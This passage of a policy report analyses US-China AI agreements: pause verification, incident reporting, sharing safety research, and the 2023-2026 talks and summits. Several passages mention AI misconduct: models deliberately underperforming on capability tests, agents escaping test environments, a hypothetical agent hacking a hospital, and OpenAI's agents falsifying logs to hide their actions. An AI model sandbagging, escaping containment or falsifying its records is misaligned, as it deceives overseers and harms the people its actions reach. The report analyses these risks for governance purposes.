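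The 19 months isn't an estimate of how long Plan A's pause would last, because the two cases differ. Plan A has no clear leader by 2035, auditors track the new chips, and a country that catches its rival cheating can destroy the rival's compute as well as restart its own. But the response window still has to be long enough for inspectors to notice a breakout, for leaders to believe them, and for the armed forces to act. If the breakout took weeks, a month of diplomatic argument would be too long.

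Leaders might not believe the inspectors. A comment in the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum praises the plan's verification system but says that "the evidence can appear and the people in charge can still explain it away". Suppose a Chinese site uses 5% more electricity than its declared work accounts for. The cause could be a faulty meter or the first sign of a breakout. An American president would find it much easier to blame the meter, because accusing China might end an agreement that pays every voter a large income and might mean having to order an attack.

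Governments could reduce this temptation by agreeing in advance that a given discrepancy leads to a temporary shutdown, which is mild enough that leaders might actually order it. The AI 2040 plan also predicts that lie detectors for people and AI systems will become reliable in the late 2030s, which would let officials prove they weren't cheating. That would help enormously, but the pause would begin before such detectors were available.

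### Who would want the deal

AI 2040 treats the American president, Congress and the companies as separate players with their own interests, but one reader complained to the AI Futures Project that it treats China as a single player. Plan A would make ordinary Chinese people much richer, but it might also leave Xi Jinping and the people around him with less power over them. Another participant answered that without the plan America would win the race, and these leaders could lose their power or their lives. That answer would persuade a leader who expects both superintelligence and an American victory, but a leader who regards AI as an important technology like any other would see the plan as a foreign demand to inspect his data centres.

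American politics could also lead to nationalising AI companies instead of a treaty with Beijing. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that most politicians see AI and China as unrelated subjects. If voters came to fear AI companies, a candidate could promise to nationalise them, which is simpler to explain than a treaty and might be more popular.

One of the plan's authors favours pitching it to the Trump administration as well as to later ones, but expects more political will later, when AI is having larger effects on the world. Waiting is risky, though, because a hidden project would have much less left to do if the deal were signed after AI could automate its own research.

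## Steps that need less trust, and what Washington and Beijing have agreed

MIRI's draft treaty and the AI 2040 plan would both put foreign inspectors in the places where a country does its most valuable AI work. An American official who isn't ready for that can look for steps that help her country even if China cheats. For example, if an American AI agent accidentally breaks into a Chinese power company, it is worth telling Beijing at once, even if China never does the same, because Beijing is then less likely to mistake the intrusion for an attack.

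Small steps can also produce evidence about a rival. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the official sees a 40% chance that China's government would honour a serious agreement. A government that would honour it would report an embarrassing AI accident 70% of the time, and one that meant to cheat would report it 20% of the time. If China reports such an accident, she should raise her estimate to 70%. If her spies discover that China had one and hid it, she should lower it to 20%. In the trust game worked out earlier, she would pause only if she was at least 43% sure that China would too, so one honest report could change her choice.

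But she would learn something from the report only if making it hurt China in some way, because either kind of government would admit to a trivial fault or to an accident the whole world had already seen. A patient government might also be truthful about small accidents for years and still cheat once a decisive advantage was within reach.

Starting small can also be a mistake. Confidence takes years to build, and AI may advance too quickly for that. A government can also use a hotline to claim that it has dealt with the problem.

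### Four steps, from least trust to most

| Step | What a state risks if its rival cheats | What it may gain anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents | Embarrassment and some technical secrets | Its accidents are less likely to look like attacks |
| Sharing safety research | Speeding up the rival | The rival is less likely to lose control |
| Promising to negotiate at a capability threshold | Time, and perhaps part of a lead | Diplomats and draft texts are ready in a crisis |
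| Matching limits on development | Its strategic position | Little, unless a second racer adds much to the danger |

The second and third steps could be swapped. A promise only to talk reveals no secrets, so it needs less trust than handing over research. It comes third because it would achieve little unless the states also slowed down while they talked.

### Which safety findings to share

Some safety research makes AI more capable as well as safer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it on the ratings, began partly as safety work and helped turn language models into useful products. Better ways to supervise AI on tasks that people can't check would also let developers train it to do those tasks well. Research into how models work internally could suggest ways to build stronger ones. Methods for getting useful work out of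 an untrustworthy system would let a rival use such systems to speed up its research.

Other findings are safer to share. A description of how an agent escaped from a test environment would help Chinese engineers fix the same flaw in their own, without making their models much more capable. Tests for whether a model hides its aims are also safer to share, though a developer could misuse them by training a model to pass. The two countries also have a reason to develop inspection equipment together, because each would have to trust it.

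The race figures from the start of the report show how much the difference matters. In an all-out race, America had an 80% chance of finishing first. An American system had a 20% chance of escaping, and a Chinese system had a 25% chance. Suppose America shares a finding that cuts the Chinese system's chance of escaping to 15%. In the last row, the finding also raises China's chance of finishing first from 20% to 25%.

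| | Loss of control | A controlled Chinese system | A controlled American system |
|---|---|---|---|
| America shares nothing | 21% | 15% | 64% |
| It shares a pure safety finding | 19% | 17% | 64% |
| It shares one that also speeds China up | 19% | 21% | 60% |

Even sharing the pure safety finding makes a Chinese victory more likely, because some Chinese projects that would have ended in accidents succeed instead. The official should share it if she thinks loss of control is even slightly worse than Chinese dominance. She should share the other finding only if she thinks loss of control is at least about 2.8 times as bad as Chinese dominance, with both measured against an American success.

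She also has a lot to gain from Chinese research. America usually finishes first in this example, so a Chinese finding that cut the American risk from 20% to 10% would lower the overall chance of losing control by eight percentage points.

### Promising now to negotiate later

The philosopher William MacAskill's *A Global Convention to Govern the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) concerns an advance commitment of this sort, under which states would negotiate once AI reached an agreed level of capability. People who disagree about the future can all make such a conditional promise. A Chinese leader who thinks runaway AI is an American fantasy expects AI never to reach that level, so he gives up nothing by signing. An American who expects AI to reach it within two years secures a meeting that might otherwise take two years to arrange. Governments may also find it easier to agree on fair rules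 for the talks before they know who will be ahead.

Somebody would have to decide when AI had reached the threshold. The leading country would know first and might not disclose it. A threshold based on test scores could be crossed unnoticed, because a model can deliberately underperform on any capability test. A threshold based on how much AI speeds up research would track the danger more closely, but outsiders would have to rely on the laboratories' own figures.

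Negotiations may also be too slow. The START treaty took nine years to negotiate, and an intelligence explosion might take months. Diplomats could prepare by drafting most of the text beforehand and leaving only the numbers open. The states could also promise to stop development for the first few weeks of the talks, but then each would have to trust the other to stop. In the worked example based on *Agreements Have a Clock*, if the leader alone stopped for three months, its lead would shrink from 100 points to 59, so the follower would have a reason to prolong the talks.

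A promise to negotiate is also easy to keep in bad faith, because a state can attend every session and refuse every proposal. Such a promise would be most useful to governments that already wanted a deal and feared they would have no time to make one.

Matched limits require much more trust, because a state that keeps to a limit while its rival cheats may be unable to recover. This is why the treaty and Plan A need so much inspection. The other three steps can begin without inspectors, and Washington and Beijing have tried versions of the first two.

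### From Woodside to Beijing

The two countries held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI in Woodside, California, in 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times. Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting an emergency channel and authorised further talks.

A large American delegation went to Geneva in 2024 with high hopes. Four people who attended told the newspaper that the Chinese side dismissed runaway AI as an almost theoretical concern and soon turned to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, says that the Chinese "naturally view" any American proposal to restrict a capability "as being a trap". They had some reason to, since America was already restricting China's access to chips, and a limit on the most advanced AI could have held China below the level America had reached.

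Sullivan's other explanation is that Chinese officials found loss of control abstract because they were more interested in using AI throughout the economy than in building AGI. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that China is behind by choice. He points out that the heads of Chinese laboratories complain about a shortage of computing power, and that some have said they may never catch up. Inspections and fair terms might help if the Chinese government fears a trap, but if it doesn't believe in the danger, it needs evidence of it first.

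The two governments did reach one agreement, in Peru in November 2024, to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Each had good reason to do this whatever the other did, since no leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war. The promise was therefore easy to make, and keeping it is little evidence that either government would keep one that required sacrifice.

Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue, but he says it didn't seem particularly interested. That changed in spring 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos, a model unusually good at breaking into computer systems, alarmed both governments. Officials quietly discussed an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing in May.

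American distrust was growing at the same time. In an April memo, the White House's science and technology office alleged that Chinese actors were copying leading American models through "industrial-scale campaigns" of distillation, and deliberately stripping out the safeguards. The office didn't accuse Beijing of endorsing this. If the allegations were right, American companies would be wary of sharing even safety work with Chinese laboratories that might be copying their models. Some Americans also think Beijing gained too much from past deals, including its entry to the World Trade Organization and an Obama-era agreement on cybersecurity. They worry that China will again win concessions by pleading that it is behind.

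Trump and Xi discussed AI only lightly at their Beijing summit of 13–15 May, and neither government's official account of the meeting mentioned it explicitly, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. Within days, Beijing confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI governance, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026).

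### The September agreement

Chinese and American teams held that dialogue in September, shortly before Xi came to Washington. In *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Roytburg (2026) contrasts the talks with Trump's public rejection of guardrails that month. In *‘Always under human control’*, Stan (2026) reports that Xi, who had warned of a "loss of control" in June, told Trump that their countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI.

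At the summit, the two governments committed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to continue the dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "SI" where the Chinese one uses "AI".

Trump said Xi seemed to like the term "super intelligence". The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The difference doesn't matter in an agreement to talk, but a treaty limiting superintelligence would need a narrower definition than Washington's.

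Neither commitment slows AI development. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The same article reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the governments to use the next round of talks to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, which would be a mild form of shared safety research.

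### What happened in November

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Three days earlier the US Commerce Department had tightened its limits on advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI "under human control", according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. Trump told the summit that AI was almost entirely positive but needed care, and that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of it. But the next day, back in Washington, he said of AI, "Problem is, it may be too super," and announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that Trump didn't say what the guardrails would be, when the two governments would negotiate them, or how they would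 apply.

Bessent said Trump and Xi agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This covers more than the 2024 nuclear accord. However, the governments haven't explained which operations count as major, how much a person must do, or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Satellite images can't show whether an officer considered an AI's recommendation or merely approved it. The rule deals with decisions deliberately delegated to AI, so it would do nothing about a system that escaped from a laboratory.

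The leaders held their November talks, but it isn't clear whether the officials in charge of the dialogue held a separate working session or exchanged any testing practices. Sinocism's *APEC meeting; Xi-Putin-Trump trilateral; Xi-Trump meeting; Conference on Aging* (2026) found little new in China's official account beyond an intention to write an "action plan" for the overall relationship. The American government had not published an account when the newsletter appeared.

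China's response to export controls has become more encouraging since Geneva. In 2024 the Chinese delegation answered American worries about AI by complaining about the controls. In 2026 America tightened them three days before a summit, but Xi still proposed cooperation on AI safety, and his side didn't mention the controls in public. Beijing may now think AI is dangerous enough to discuss despite other disputes, or the talks may commit it to so little that it would gain nothing by cancelling them. Xi's warnings about AI could also reflect either real concern or self-interest, since the country that is behind benefits if the country ahead is cautious.

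### One incident report

The incident channel is the most practical measure the governments have agreed on, but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent's hacking skills, and the agent escapes and breaks into a Guangzhou hospital's computers.

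Whether America should report this depends on the threshold. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. America would then have to tell China as soon as the agent got in. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts a hospital down. That threshold would let America wait until the hospital had closed, when a warning would do less good. But a low threshold might produce so many reports that officials stopped reading them.

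The company would have to notice the escape before anyone could report it. OpenAI's agents falsified logs to hide their actions during the attack on Hugging Face, so detection could take a while. The company would then tell the US government, which would decide whether the incident met the threshold and, if so, inform a Chinese counterpart. Triolo says both countries would first need domestic systems that require AI companies to report serious incidents, and probably technical staff to run the channel. If the agent had reached something like nuclear command systems, Melanie Sisson of Brookings would want both leaders told quickly.

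A useful report would include when the agent got in, which machines it had touched, how to recognise it, and whether it was still active. Chinese officials would learn that an American company's containment had failed, and roughly how good its unreleased model was at hacking. They would also learn which weakness the agent had used, and could repair it or use it against other hospitals, including American ones. American intelligence agencies might object to sharing the report if they were using the same weakness themselves.

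Beijing would then have to decide whether to believe the report. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it wasn't attacking deliberately. A government that had launched a deliberate attack might well call it an accident. America could offer to switch the agent off at a pre-announced time, but that would only prove that Americans controlled it. The claim of an accident would be more believable if they couldn't switch the agent off, but the situation would then be much worse.

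All this gives the official reasons to stay silent. Suppose a report does America 2 units of harm, through embarrassment and lost secrets, if Beijing believes it, and that America suffers 10 units if Beijing concludes that it attacked a hospital. If America says nothing, Beijing reaches that conclusion only if it traces the agent on its own. Reporting is then better if the chance of being traced is above 20%. But if Beijing would disbelieve one honest report in four and conclude that America attacked, reporting does 4 units of harm on average, and is better only if the chance of being traced is above 40%.

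Based on these numbers, several changes could give governments more reason to be honest. Better detection in the victim's country raises the chance of tracing an accident to the country responsible. A history of truthful reports raises the chance that a new one is believed, which is a reason to practise by reporting minor accidents. Each government could also promise not to use a report as grounds for sanctions, though that promise would be hard to keep if patients had died. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful in tense periods, but that its survival depends on how well the two sides protect the sensitive information shared through it.

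### How ready they are for a verified limit

To agree on a verified limit, the governments would need to choose something to measure, let each other measure it, and decide what happens after a violation. There is no public record of them doing any of these things. Both leaders have said that people must stay in control of AI, and both are willing to discuss it while competing, but neither government has offered to slow its own companies or admit the other's inspectors.

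People who follow the talks expect little more. Chan told AFP he thought an AI arms control treaty was "very, very unlikely" any time soon. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said before Shenzhen that the modest results in September might be close to the most the relationship allowed. He thinks America's lead is narrow enough for China to believe it can catch up, which complicates cooperation. Chan thinks the lead also helps, because Trump is confident that America is ahead and so has more freedom to approve talks.

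The United States still aims to stay ahead. On the day he announced the guardrails, Trump repeated that "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Cui Fan, a Chinese economist quoted there, thinks Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. Cui was speaking to state media, but his account fairly describes what Bessent has said, and an American official could accept it and see nothing wrong with it.

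Trump also said he wouldn't allow American companies to build data centres abroad. If he meant it, he has ruled out the part of Plan A that would put America's newest chips in Mongolia, within China's reach.

Still, failure to agree on limits in 2026 doesn't rule out a later agreement. In little more than two years, the two governments went from discussing loss of control as an academic topic in Geneva to setting up a channel for it, largely because of alarming events. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Progress could include a published definition of an "incident" and a law in each country requiring AI companies to report their accidents to the government. Without such a law, neither government can count on learning about accidents that it could report to the other.
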